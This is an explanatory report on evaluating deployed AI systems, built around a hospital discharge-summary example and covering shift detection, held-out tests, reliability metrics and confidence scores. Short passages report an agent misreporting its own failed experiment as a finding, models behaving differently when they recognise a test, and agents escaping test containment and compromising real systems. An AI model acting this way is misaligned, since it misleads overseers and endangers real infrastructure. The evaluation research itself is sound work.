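A detector can also miss an input that any person would recognise as new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. A random dog picture scored as more unusual than a random familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The classifier was never trained to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them. Language models learn from much broader data, but their embeddings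 could likewise place a transplant record among ordinary kidney cases.

### Detecting a change in the whole stream

A simple way to compare two sets of records is to train a classifier to tell them apart. The hospital labels its 600 tested records "old" and 600 from this month "new", trains the classifier on 400 of each, and tries it on the remaining 400. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time, with about a 5% chance of exceeding 54% accuracy. An accuracy of 70% would be strong evidence of a change, and the words the classifier relies on may show what changed.

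The classifier will use any difference between the records, including irrelevant ones. It could separate them perfectly by date, so the hospital has to remove the dates first. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If the hospital runs an independent test every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year when nothing changes.

Small changes are hard to detect this way. If transplant patients make up 2% of the new records and everything else is the same, even the best possible classifier would be right only 51% of the time. The hospital would need about 15,000 held-out records to have a good chance of detecting the change. Comparing each ward or clinic separately would work better.

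For continuous monitoring, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, control the average number of inputs between false alarms. Before each new record arrives, their method uses past records to choose a function that should be higher if the stream has changed, such as one that scores mentions of immune-suppressing drugs. It then calculates the return rₜ, which is the function's value for the new record minus its average over a calibration set from before monitoring began, and updates a running total:

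Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ),

where λₜ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, the returns average about zero and M grows by about 1 per record. After a change, good bets make it grow exponentially. If λₜrₜ were 0.1 for every record, M would pass 100,000 after 96 records. With the alarm set at 100,000, the hospital should expect at most about one false alarm a year.

This guarantee is only approximate because the calibration set is finite, but Zhou and colleagues found that sets as small as 30 worked well. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, methods that adapted their bets detected changes faster than methods with fixed bets at the same false-alarm rate.

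The calibration data must stay separate from the live stream. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) likewise freezes its reference data before monitoring starts. If the hospital kept replacing old reference records with recent ones, a slow change could go unnoticed for years. Monitoring the inputs won't reveal changes in the model, the retrieval system or the tools, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as further sources of drift.

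MAUVE measures how much any two collections of text differ, though researchers developed it to compare machine-written text with human writing. It embeds all the texts, clusters the embeddings, and calculates the share of each collection that falls in each cluster, which gives two distributions, P and Q. It then forms a series of mixtures, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measures how far P and Q each are from every mixture. These measurements trace a curve, and the area under it is the score, which ranges from near 0 when the collections hardly overlap to near 1 when they are very similar.

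MAUVE needs a good sample from each period, and its value depends on the embedding model and the clusters. Even two random samples from the same stream will score a little below 1. To avoid mistaking this gap for a shift, the hospital should first compare random samples of its old records with each other.

### The LENS study of real user prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses MAUVE to test whether larger shifts harm performance more. Its evaluation framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. It has 192 settings, each pairing training prompts from one period, user group or region with test prompts from another. The user groups differed in how early people appeared in the data and how many prompts they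 sent a day. The nine regions included California, Paris and Tokyo.

The experiment used 81 fine-tuned models, made by training three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of prompts and responses. Each setting also had a comparison model trained on data from the new period, group or region. Both models answered the same 100 new prompts, and GPT-4o, as the judge, picked the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the model trained on the old data lost.

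| What changed | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested |

The average loss rate was 73%. For user groups, Seegmiller and Preum give 88% in some parts of the paper and 87% in others. A loss rate measures how often the comparison model's answer was better, not how often a model's answer was wrong. If both models answered all 100 prompts acceptably but the comparison model was slightly better each time, the loss rate would be 100% and the error rate zero. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so losing 44% and winning 37% is only a modest disadvantage. The results for user groups and regions are far more one-sided.

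MAUVE was useful for tracking change over time. As the gap between the training and test months grew, the prompts moved further apart and the loss rate tended to rise. But it was poor for comparing different kinds of change, because user groups had shifted the least by this measure, yet their models lost about twice as often as those in the time settings.

Part of that difference may come from the study's design. In the time settings, the comparison model's training data covered the old months as well as the new ones, so the two models had learned from similar prompts. For user groups and regions, the two models' training data came from separate groups or places. But MAUVE didn't predict the losses well even when comparing user groups with regions. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, with a MAUVE of 0.54, while the user-group models lost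 87% despite a higher average MAUVE of 0.61.

Perplexity barely changed with the shifts, and for user groups it was slightly lower than for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts were unfamiliar.

They also read 90 pairs of prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates. One prompt from Paris was in French, although the study was meant to include only English prompts, so non-English prompts may account for some of the regional shift.

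The results may not carry over to frontier models. The study's models were small, and each learned to follow instructions using at most 10,000 examples from a narrow source, while frontier developers use much more varied data. The hospital also hasn't fine-tuned its model on its own patients. But its developers wrote the prompt with certain cases in mind, so the hospital has a milder version of the same problem.

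### Rare facts and training data

Besides an input's distance from the test set, it matters how often the relevant fact appeared in the model's training data, because the model may lack facts that seldom appeared there. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about such facts, calls a question "long-tail" if its subject appears less often than a chosen threshold.

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues reported that language models did poorly on questions when related information had appeared only a few times in their training data, and that larger models still struggled. *RPDR* adds that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. In a hospital, a model could give a patient with a rare disease the follow-up plan for a common one.

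*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later research and concludes that larger models have raised average performance, but failures on infrequent knowledge persist. An overall accuracy score could therefore rise without much improvement on rare diseases.

*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) groups questions by how many pretraining documents contain all their keywords, and finds that giving the model a relevant retrieved document greatly reduces the long-tail problem. The hospital could similarly add its own guidance on a rare disease to the prompt.

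Measuring how often a fact appears in the training data is harder, because most developers don't disclose that data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests 32 models on 1,094 long-tail questions, instead counts how often facts appear in a public collection of text, and treats its results about frequency as associations. The hospital could use the number of published articles on a disease as a rough guide to how well the model covers it, but not as evidence that the model's drafts are correct.

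### Why distance is a weak guide to error

A system can handle some inputs correctly even when they are far from the tested ones. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the safety classifier on its own correctly passed every harmless Swahili conversation, although nearly all of them were far from the reference data. This doesn't show that it would have caught unsafe conversations in Swahili. Systems can also fail on inputs close to the tested ones. If a ward switches from recording a dose in milligrams to recording it in micrograms, its records will look almost the same as before, but a draft that uses the wrong unit will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

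Distance can help the hospital choose which drafts to grade, but it can't replace grading. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors a model's error more directly, estimating it with the help of a limited number of human labels. One of its experiments gradually increases the share of questions a medical model gets from another field.

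### What a correction for observed differences leaves out

If the hospital knows how its live records differ from the tested ones, it can try to correct its estimated error rate. It did this in a simple way when it gave rare-disease patients their real share of the total. A more general method gives each tested case a weight, w, which is how much more common that kind of case is in use than in the test. It also trains a model to predict errors from the inputs:

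corrected error rate = average of w × (actual error − predicted error) over tested cases + average predicted error over live cases.

Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are right. But both depend on what the hospital can observe. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that some differences lie outside the text, such as who wrote it, and others are in the text but are lost when a model converts it into numbers. Correcting for the observed differences does not remove these.

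Suppose temporary doctors wrote the notes for 10% of the tested cases but write them for 50% of live ones. The system makes serious errors in 5% of drafts based on their notes and 1% of the rest. If the records don't show who wrote the notes and otherwise look the same as before, every weight is 1. The corrected error rate stays at 1.4%, but the true rate rises to 3%.

Lin and colleagues calculate how bad the error could be:

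worst-case error = corrected error + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The hospital can estimate σ and ν from its data. σ is the typical gap between actual and predicted errors, and ν is the typical size of the weights. The other three quantities describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much of the unexplained variation in errors they account for, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how strongly those two effects are correlated.

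In the example, σ is about 0.117, ν is 1, C_Y is about 0.10, C_D is about 1.33 and ρ is 1. Their product is 0.016, so the worst case is 1.4% + 1.6% = 3%, which is the true rate. In practice, the hospital couldn't do this calculation because it wouldn't know the three values that depend on the missing information. If it assumed C_D was half as large, it would calculate a worst case of 2.2%, which is too low.

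Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by hiding an available variable and measuring how much difference it makes. The hospital could hide the ward, for example, and assume that whatever it can't observe matters no more than the ward does. The hospital can't confirm that assumption from its data. It also can't use a standard value, because the best one varies between datasets. When Lin and colleagues used their bound to train models, the best assumed strength (the product of ρ, C_Y and C_D) was about 0.8 for a dataset on emotion in text and 0.06 for one on hate speech.

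They also tested the bound on GPT-4.1, using competition mathematics problems and altered versions of them. Some alterations changed a problem's logic, while others changed only surface details such as the numbers. The standard correction was too optimistic for both kinds, but more so for the changes in logic. Most of the simpler models they used to compare the texts detected hardly any difference between the original problems and those with changed logic, so GPT-4.1 did worse than the correction predicted even on nearby inputs.

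As Lin and colleagues increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the worst-case estimate eventually matched GPT-4.1's true performance. A suitable value therefore existed, but they found it by using the right answers to the altered problems, which a validator would not have when choosing the value.

The method also requires every kind of live input to have had some chance of appearing in the test. Transplant patients had none, so the bound doesn't apply to them at any assumed strength.

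## Tests built to resemble unfamiliar inputs

The hospital can test the system on cases that differ in chosen ways from its original 600, before such cases turn up on the wards. These tests can provide evidence about patients the original test left out, which no calculation can supply. The table lists the main kinds of test, roughly in order of how far they depart from familiar cases.

| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
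|---|---|---|
| Same input, repeated | Success on these inputs was not luck | Every other input |
| Input reworded | The system copes with wordings like those tried | New content |
| Tools and formats altered | The system copes with the faults and changes tried | Other faults, new content |
| Cases held out by date, site or user group | Results extend beyond the cases the developers worked with | Later dates, other sites and groups |
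| Tasks written by experts | Outputs meet a professional standard on that work | Other people's work |
| Blind test | The developers did not train or tune on the items | Whether the items resemble the intended use |

### Repeating the same input

Rabanser and colleagues tested the effects of repetition, rewording and altered tools on the same set of agents, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys had passed an audit.

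Each agent tried each task five times with the same instructions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero where the model allowed it. Outputs can still differ between runs because rounding in the model's calculations can change with the load on the server.

If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the agent's consistency on that task is

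(2p̂ − 1)²,

and its overall consistency is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1. Four successes give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so a single failure costs almost two thirds of the score. Three successes give 0.04.

An agent whose success is as random as a coin toss scores 0.2 on average over five runs, rather than 0. It has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring 1, a 5 in 16 chance of scoring 0.36 and a 10 in 16 chance of scoring 0.04. A score of 0.3 is therefore closer to chance than it looks. With 100 runs, the coin-toss average would fall to 0.01.

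Five failures in five runs also give a score of 1, because the measure is designed to exclude how capable the agent is, so consistency is worth reading only alongside accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and scores 1, while the other has a 60% chance on every task and scores about 0.23 on average. A hospital could learn which tasks the first agent fails and give them to a person, but it could not do this with the second.

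Consistency was low for all 15 models, and current frontier models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA.

The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton University researchers sent to NIST in March, draws on an earlier version of this study. It urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of evaluation. NIST's draft had treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

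For the hospital, having two doctors grade five drafts of all 600 cases would take 1,000 hours. A program could instead compare the medicines and doses across the five drafts of each case and send only the disagreements to a doctor. This would catch a dose that changes from draft to draft but miss the same wrong dose in all five.

### Rewording the request

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each task five ways without changing its meaning. They divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, as does one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18%, so this measure should also be read alongside accuracy.

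Models varied substantially in how sensitive they were to rewording. The latest were generally somewhat less sensitive, but many agents still did worse on reworded requests.

Such a test depends on the quality of its rewordings. If a rewording drops a condition, the right answer changes, and the agent may be marked wrong for a correct answer. In hospital notes, for example, replacing "ramipril held" with "ramipril stopped" can lose information, because doctors usually write "held" for a drug they mean to restart. Someone who knows the field therefore has to read the rewordings before anyone scores the outputs. Rewordings from a single model are also likely to be tidier than a tired doctor's notes, so the hospital should include some real notes that record the same facts in different ways.

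### Altering tools and formats

The same study tested what happens when an agent's tools do not work as expected. The researchers injected faults, such as failed logins and errors from the services an agent calls, with a probability of 0.2. Separately, they renamed fields and changed the format of dates and other data.

Neither change did much harm to most models, and scores clustered near the maximum. If calls fail independently at that rate, an agent that retries each failed call once will be blocked on only 4% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with rephrased instructions. The reason may be that a failed call returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try something else, while a reworded instruction gives no sign that anything has changed.

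If that is right, the result is weak evidence about silent faults. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy link stops updating and returns last week's doses without an error. The draft will look normal but could be dangerous in the transplant clinic. The hospital can test for this by giving the system an outdated medicines list alongside notes that give a newer dose, then checking whether the system flags the conflict in its draft.

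### Whether capable systems need separate reliability tests

Rabanser and colleagues average an agent's scores for consistency, robustness to changes and the quality of its stated confidence into one reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

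The paper used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, so other programs might have produced different profiles. It also warns that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

Such measures are useful when agents are imperfect, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways. A critic could object that the measures are redundant, since a capable enough agent is also a reliable one. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is necessarily consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that harder benchmarks will keep replacing the ones agents master.

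If an agent succeeds on a share a of all attempts, its consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², the score it would get if every task had the same success rate. At 80% accuracy, consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it is informative. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96. The objection therefore has some merit for the hospital, where about 99.3% of drafts had no serious error and a consistency score would add almost nothing. Rerunning the four failed cases would still show whether the system fails on them every time or only sometimes.

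The calculation doesn't apply to rewording. An agent could answer 99% of the original questions correctly and still do badly on paraphrases of them, and no measurement on the originals would reveal this.

### Changing a fact in the record

Rewording tests whether the output stays the same when it should. The hospital also needs to know whether the output reflects relevant changes in the facts, which it can test by altering one fact in a real record.

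Many patients with severe asthma take a steroid for about five days and then stop. For a patient who also has Addison's disease, a rare condition in which the body makes too little of its own steroid, stopping could be fatal. The hospital can add this diagnosis and the patient's long-term steroid prescription to an ordinary asthma record, then check whether the draft includes an instruction for the patient's own doctor to continue the long-term steroid. A specialist has to edit the record, because careless edits could make it contradict itself.

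Grading is quick because a doctor needs to check only the altered fact. At one minute per draft, 200 pairs of original and altered records would take under seven hours. Suppose the system handles the steroid plan correctly in 196 of the originals but in only 170 of the altered records. The system then probably got some of the 196 right because it wrote the usual plan, which happened to fit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) would count such a case as a failure of reasoning even though the output was correct.

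A pass would show that the system can detect one unusual line in an otherwise ordinary record. The record of someone who has had Addison's disease for twenty years differs in many other ways, none of which appear in the altered cases. The altered cases are useful for finding faults before they affect patients with rare diseases, but they can't show how often the system would fail for real patients with Addison's.

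### Familiar objects in unfamiliar images

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench* to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on familiar things in unfamiliar circumstances, such as an object that has little to do with the rest of the scene or appears in an unusual form. They reasoned that nobody can list every category these models have seen, so a test built on "new" categories would prove little.

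The benchmark's images come from public collections of everyday scenes and street traffic. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each image matched the name of an object in it. An object counted as hard if both models scored it as a poor match or ranked another object above it, and as simple if only one did. People then checked samples. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 18,000 of them hard. It includes two questions about each object, whether the image contains it and whether the image does not, so a model gains nothing by always answering yes.

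Most of the ten models tested, including GPT-4o at 26%, were 20% to 30% less accurate on hard items than on ordinary ones. Most errors were omissions. Several models found around 90% of the ordinary objects, but two of them, LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL, found fewer than half of the hard ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on hard items by about 10% for Gemini and two versions of InternVL.

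These models are from around 2024, and newer ones may do better. Part of the drop in accuracy also comes from the selection method, which chose items that two other models had already found difficult. For models with undisclosed training data, the benchmark's makers treat the drop as evidence that the items are unfamiliar. This reasoning is circular, because an item can be difficult without being unfamiliar. A bicycle half hidden behind a van is hard to see however many bicycles the training data contained. The results do show that these models overlook objects at the edge of a scene, which matters for tasks such as reading a scanned drug chart with a dose written in the margin.

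### Holding out cases by date, site or user group

Real cases that the developers never worked with contain changes that nobody thought to make in the altered cases. If the hospital's developers wrote the prompt using cases from January to June, the hospital can test it on cases from July onwards. It can also keep one ward's records away from the developers and use them only for the final test. The choice of what to hold out matters. In the LENS study of real user prompts, models did much worse across user groups than across time.

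Holding out by site gives the hospital its first evidence about transplant patients. Suppose another hospital with an established transplant clinic lets it test the system on 300 records, and doctors find no tenfold dose errors. This rules out an error rate above 1% at that site with 95% confidence. If the new clinic's patients and notes are similar, the first hospital can expect at most about 20 such errors in 2,000 summaries a year. Transplant doctors at both hospitals can examine that similarity, for example by comparing the drugs they use and how they record doses.

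Holding out by date serves a different purpose for general models, because it can show whether a model solves a problem or remembers the solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The technique in that paper improves a model by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the technique's performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

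The test has used only one technique so far, and a model that fell short on it might match another. The test will also stop measuring invention once a developer trains a new model on text that includes the paper. The hospital's date split will stay valid longer because its records are not on the web, but not if the developers start using the July cases to improve the prompt.

### Tasks from professional work

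Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, while much professional work involves gathering context and deciding what matters. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored AI outputs against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their outputs if an employee had submitted them.

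One of the failures would have been hard to catch with an answer key. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Each step in the write-up may look reasonable, and only someone who knows how such experiments go wrong would suspect the token limit.

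*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but on Epoch's own tasks they averaged 82% and 65% respectively. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

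A buyer who relied on the index would have expected the two models to do equally well at this work. But a gap between averages over so few tasks can depend on two or three of them. With October's 11 tasks, one model could fall 17 points behind on average by scoring about 60 points lower on just three. Epoch also removed a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If evaluators drop the tasks that models pass, the remaining ones will always make automation look distant. The hospital should keep the cases its system passes, since a later version may fail them.

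The same two models ranked in the opposite order on another set of expert tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks that they made with 14 specialised data companies, in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite weak results in software engineering. Both rankings can be right because the two sets test different work. Neither set tests discharge summaries, so the hospital would learn more from twenty difficult cases written by its own specialists than from either ranking.

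### Leaked items and blind tests

Contamination inflates a score more when more of the test items have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of unseen questions of a certain kind, but 30% of the test items were in its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Its score will be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%.

Test items can leak into training data by accident, because people post benchmark questions and answers on the web and developers collect web text for training. Developers may also tune a model to a public test without training it on the questions. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an agent with web access can look up the answers during the test. They recommend tests that generate fresh variations, with renamed fields or reordered data, instead of using a fixed list of items.

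Another remedy is to keep the test items secret. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests voluntarily submitted models on "blind" data that their developers never see. In the first three tasks, vision-language models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers and other experts can also contribute datasets, and that NIST will test leading models on them and return the comparison. The programme will expand in four phases, starting with a limited number of outside models. NIST warns that results on so few datasets should not be taken to predict performance in all real applications, and that publishing a result does not mean it endorses the product.

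The contributor's track could suit a group of hospitals with a collection of rare-disease cases none of them wants to publish, though AITE doesn't yet cover written summaries. A blind test would show them that a good score didn't come from the model having already seen the cases, but they still wouldn't know whether the cases resemble next year's patients.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a test's answer keys, which is how they found the wrong ones in τ-bench. The protection that secrecy gives can also weaken as the test is used. When an evaluator sends questions to a model over the internet, they reach the supplier's servers, so the hospital needs a contract that stops the supplier from training on them. Even with that contract, a developer who submits twenty versions of a model to the same blind test and keeps the best has begun to fit the model to the test.

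### When a model recognises a test

A model may detect signs that it is being tested even if it has never seen the question before. For example, an invented patient may be called John Test, have round laboratory values and stay in a hospital where every database responds instantly. If the model behaves differently when such signs are present, the test doesn't measure the behaviour that live users will get. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because models learn from a lot of exam-like text and may work more carefully when a prompt resembles an exam.

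Suppose the hospital's system makes serious errors in 0.5% of drafts when the record looks like a test and 3% when it looks real. If 80% of the test records look artificial, the measured error rate will be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. The hospital would expect 1,000 serious errors a year but get 3,000.

The hospital can check for this by presenting the same patients to the model twice, once with the signs of a test and once as the ward would send them. If it compared the two sets of drafts as separate groups, it would need about 770 drafts in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 3%. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out the problem, because the model might respond to a sign that appears in both versions.

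Removing the signs of a test is safe for a system that only writes drafts, but the more closely a test resembles the real world, the more real damage an agent can do in it. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment or affected real systems while evaluators had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards. PYMNTS notes that AITE's launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators therefore have to make an agent's test environment convincing while keeping it isolated from real systems.

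### Building tests from live traffic

Real inputs make the most realistic test. Before release, the hospital could run the system in the background for two weeks on every patient who goes home, while doctors continue to write the letters. This would produce about 3,800 drafts, and graders could assess a random 600 of them. The system would receive exactly what it would receive in use, so nothing in the inputs would mark them as a test.

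Conversations are harder to reuse because the customer's later messages reply to the old assistant's answers. If a bank replays last month's messages to a new assistant and it asks for an account number, the customer's next recorded message may be thanks for advice the new assistant never gave. OpenAI's study of its GPT-5 models avoided much of this problem by having the new model write only the next reply. That method can't show whether a small mistake early in a conversation would grow into a large one.

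Testers can play the part of customers. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST pilot, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), that combines tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and field tests in which people use it in realistic scenarios. NIST hopes that these testers will reveal effects that nobody knew to look for. Unlike customers in recorded conversations, testers can react to what the system writes. But they know they are in a test, and a volunteer who pretends to have lost a bank card may write more calmly than someone who has lost one.

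Live traffic also changes once people know about the system. After release, the hospital's doctors may write shorter notes because they expect the system to fill the gaps, or start pasting in text that they think it handles well. The two weeks of background testing would not show either habit. Real traffic contains few rare cases, too. The 3,800 drafts would include about 115 for patients with rare diseases and none for the transplant clinic, so the hospital would still need its borrowed records and altered cases to learn how the system handles the clinic's patients before the clinic opens.

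## Scores that estimate whether an output is right

A confidence score is a number given to each output that should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. The hospital can't tell from even a very good set of test cases which of next week's drafts will be wrong, but with a reliable score it could send the low-scoring drafts to a specialist. Unlike detectors of unfamiliar records, which use only the input, a confidence score also depends on how the model responds to the input, so it could pass a good draft about an unusual patient and flag a bad one about an ordinary patient.

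### Where the scores come from

The score that needs the least compute uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text. For a four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.22. Longer texts have smaller products, so evaluators often average over the tokens with a geometric mean, as perplexity does, which gives 0.68 here. Either way, a low score may only mean that the answer has many possible wordings. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer.

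Evaluators can also prompt the model to give its confidence in an answer as a number from 0 to 100. In another method, called P(True), they show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability it assigns to the word "True".

Other scores measure agreement. The system answers the same question several times, and a second model compares the answers in pairs. If they conflict, the score is low.

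Evaluators with access to a model's weights can train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. To train it, they collect answers, grade each as right or wrong, and record the model's activations for each one. Of these methods, only this one needs graded answers to produce a score.

The hospital rents its model, so it can ask for a stated confidence, sample repeated answers, and use token probabilities if the supplier provides them, but it can't see the activations. A discharge summary contains dozens of claims, and a single score wouldn't show which of them is doubtful. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) recommend splitting long texts into claims and scoring each one, though they note that this still works less well than scoring short answers.

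### Semantic entropy in three steps

Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of agreement. The evaluator first samples several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ. Next, a model that judges whether one text implies another sorts them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. Finally, the evaluator computes the entropy of the groups,

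semantic entropy = −Σ p(Cᵢ) ln p(Cᵢ),

where p(Cᵢ) is the probability of group i. The simplest estimate of p(Cᵢ) is the group's share of the samples.

Suppose the hospital's system answers ten times how long a patient should take an antibiotic. Seven answers mean five days, two mean seven days and one means ten days. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

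Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. High entropy means low confidence.

The result depends on choices unrelated to the patient. If the grouping model wrongly split the seven matching answers into groups of four and three because of their wording, the entropy would rise to 1.28. If the evaluator set the sampling temperature to zero, the ten answers would probably be identical and the entropy would be 0, however doubtful the answer. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper critical of these methods, therefore argues that researchers should report how a score performs over a range of settings instead of only at the best one.

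### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are right. Of all the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts outputs into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

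A score discriminates if right outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals

AUROC = P(a random right output scores higher than a random wrong one),

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A score can be well calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a system gives ten answers, eight of them right. If every answer gets a score of 0.8, the ECE is 0, but the AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. If the right answers get 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.95, the AUROC is 1, but the ECE is 0.182 because all ten answers fall in the top bin, where the average score is 0.982 and the accuracy is 0.8.

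The overconfident score is more useful because anyone with graded examples can convert 0.99 and 0.95 into more realistic numbers without changing their order. Conversion cannot help when every answer has the same score. The hospital could attach a confidence of 99.3% to every draft, which would match its test result almost perfectly, but doctors could not use it to choose which drafts to reread. A conversion fitted to graded drafts for ordinary inpatients may also be wrong for the transplant clinic.

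### Do the scores measure anything more than consistency?

Chen and colleagues argue that most of these methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other rather than whether they are right. The argument is clearest for semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. The calculation doesn't use the patient's record or a textbook, so the entropy is 0 whether the model gives the same wrong answer ten times or the same right one. Methods that build a network of similarities between answers have the same limitation, because they in effect estimate how many different meanings the answers contain.

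The argument is weaker for P(True), which doesn't compare answers. Chen and colleagues plotted the internal activity of a 32-billion-parameter model and found that answers with high and low P(True) scores formed separate clusters. This shows that the score reflects a difference inside the model, but that difference might still be related to whether the answers are correct. Chen and colleagues also exempt some methods from their critique, including raw token probabilities, comparisons between separately trained models, and classifiers trained on graded answers.

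They also found that the methods disagree about which answers are doubtful. For one set of science questions, they listed the 10% that each method rated most uncertain, then compared two lists at a time by dividing the number of questions on both by the number on at least one. The result for semantic entropy and P(True) was 0.08, while two random lists would give about 0.05. This small overlap is a good reason not to trust either score without testing it, and it fits poorly with the claim that the methods are all versions of the same thing.

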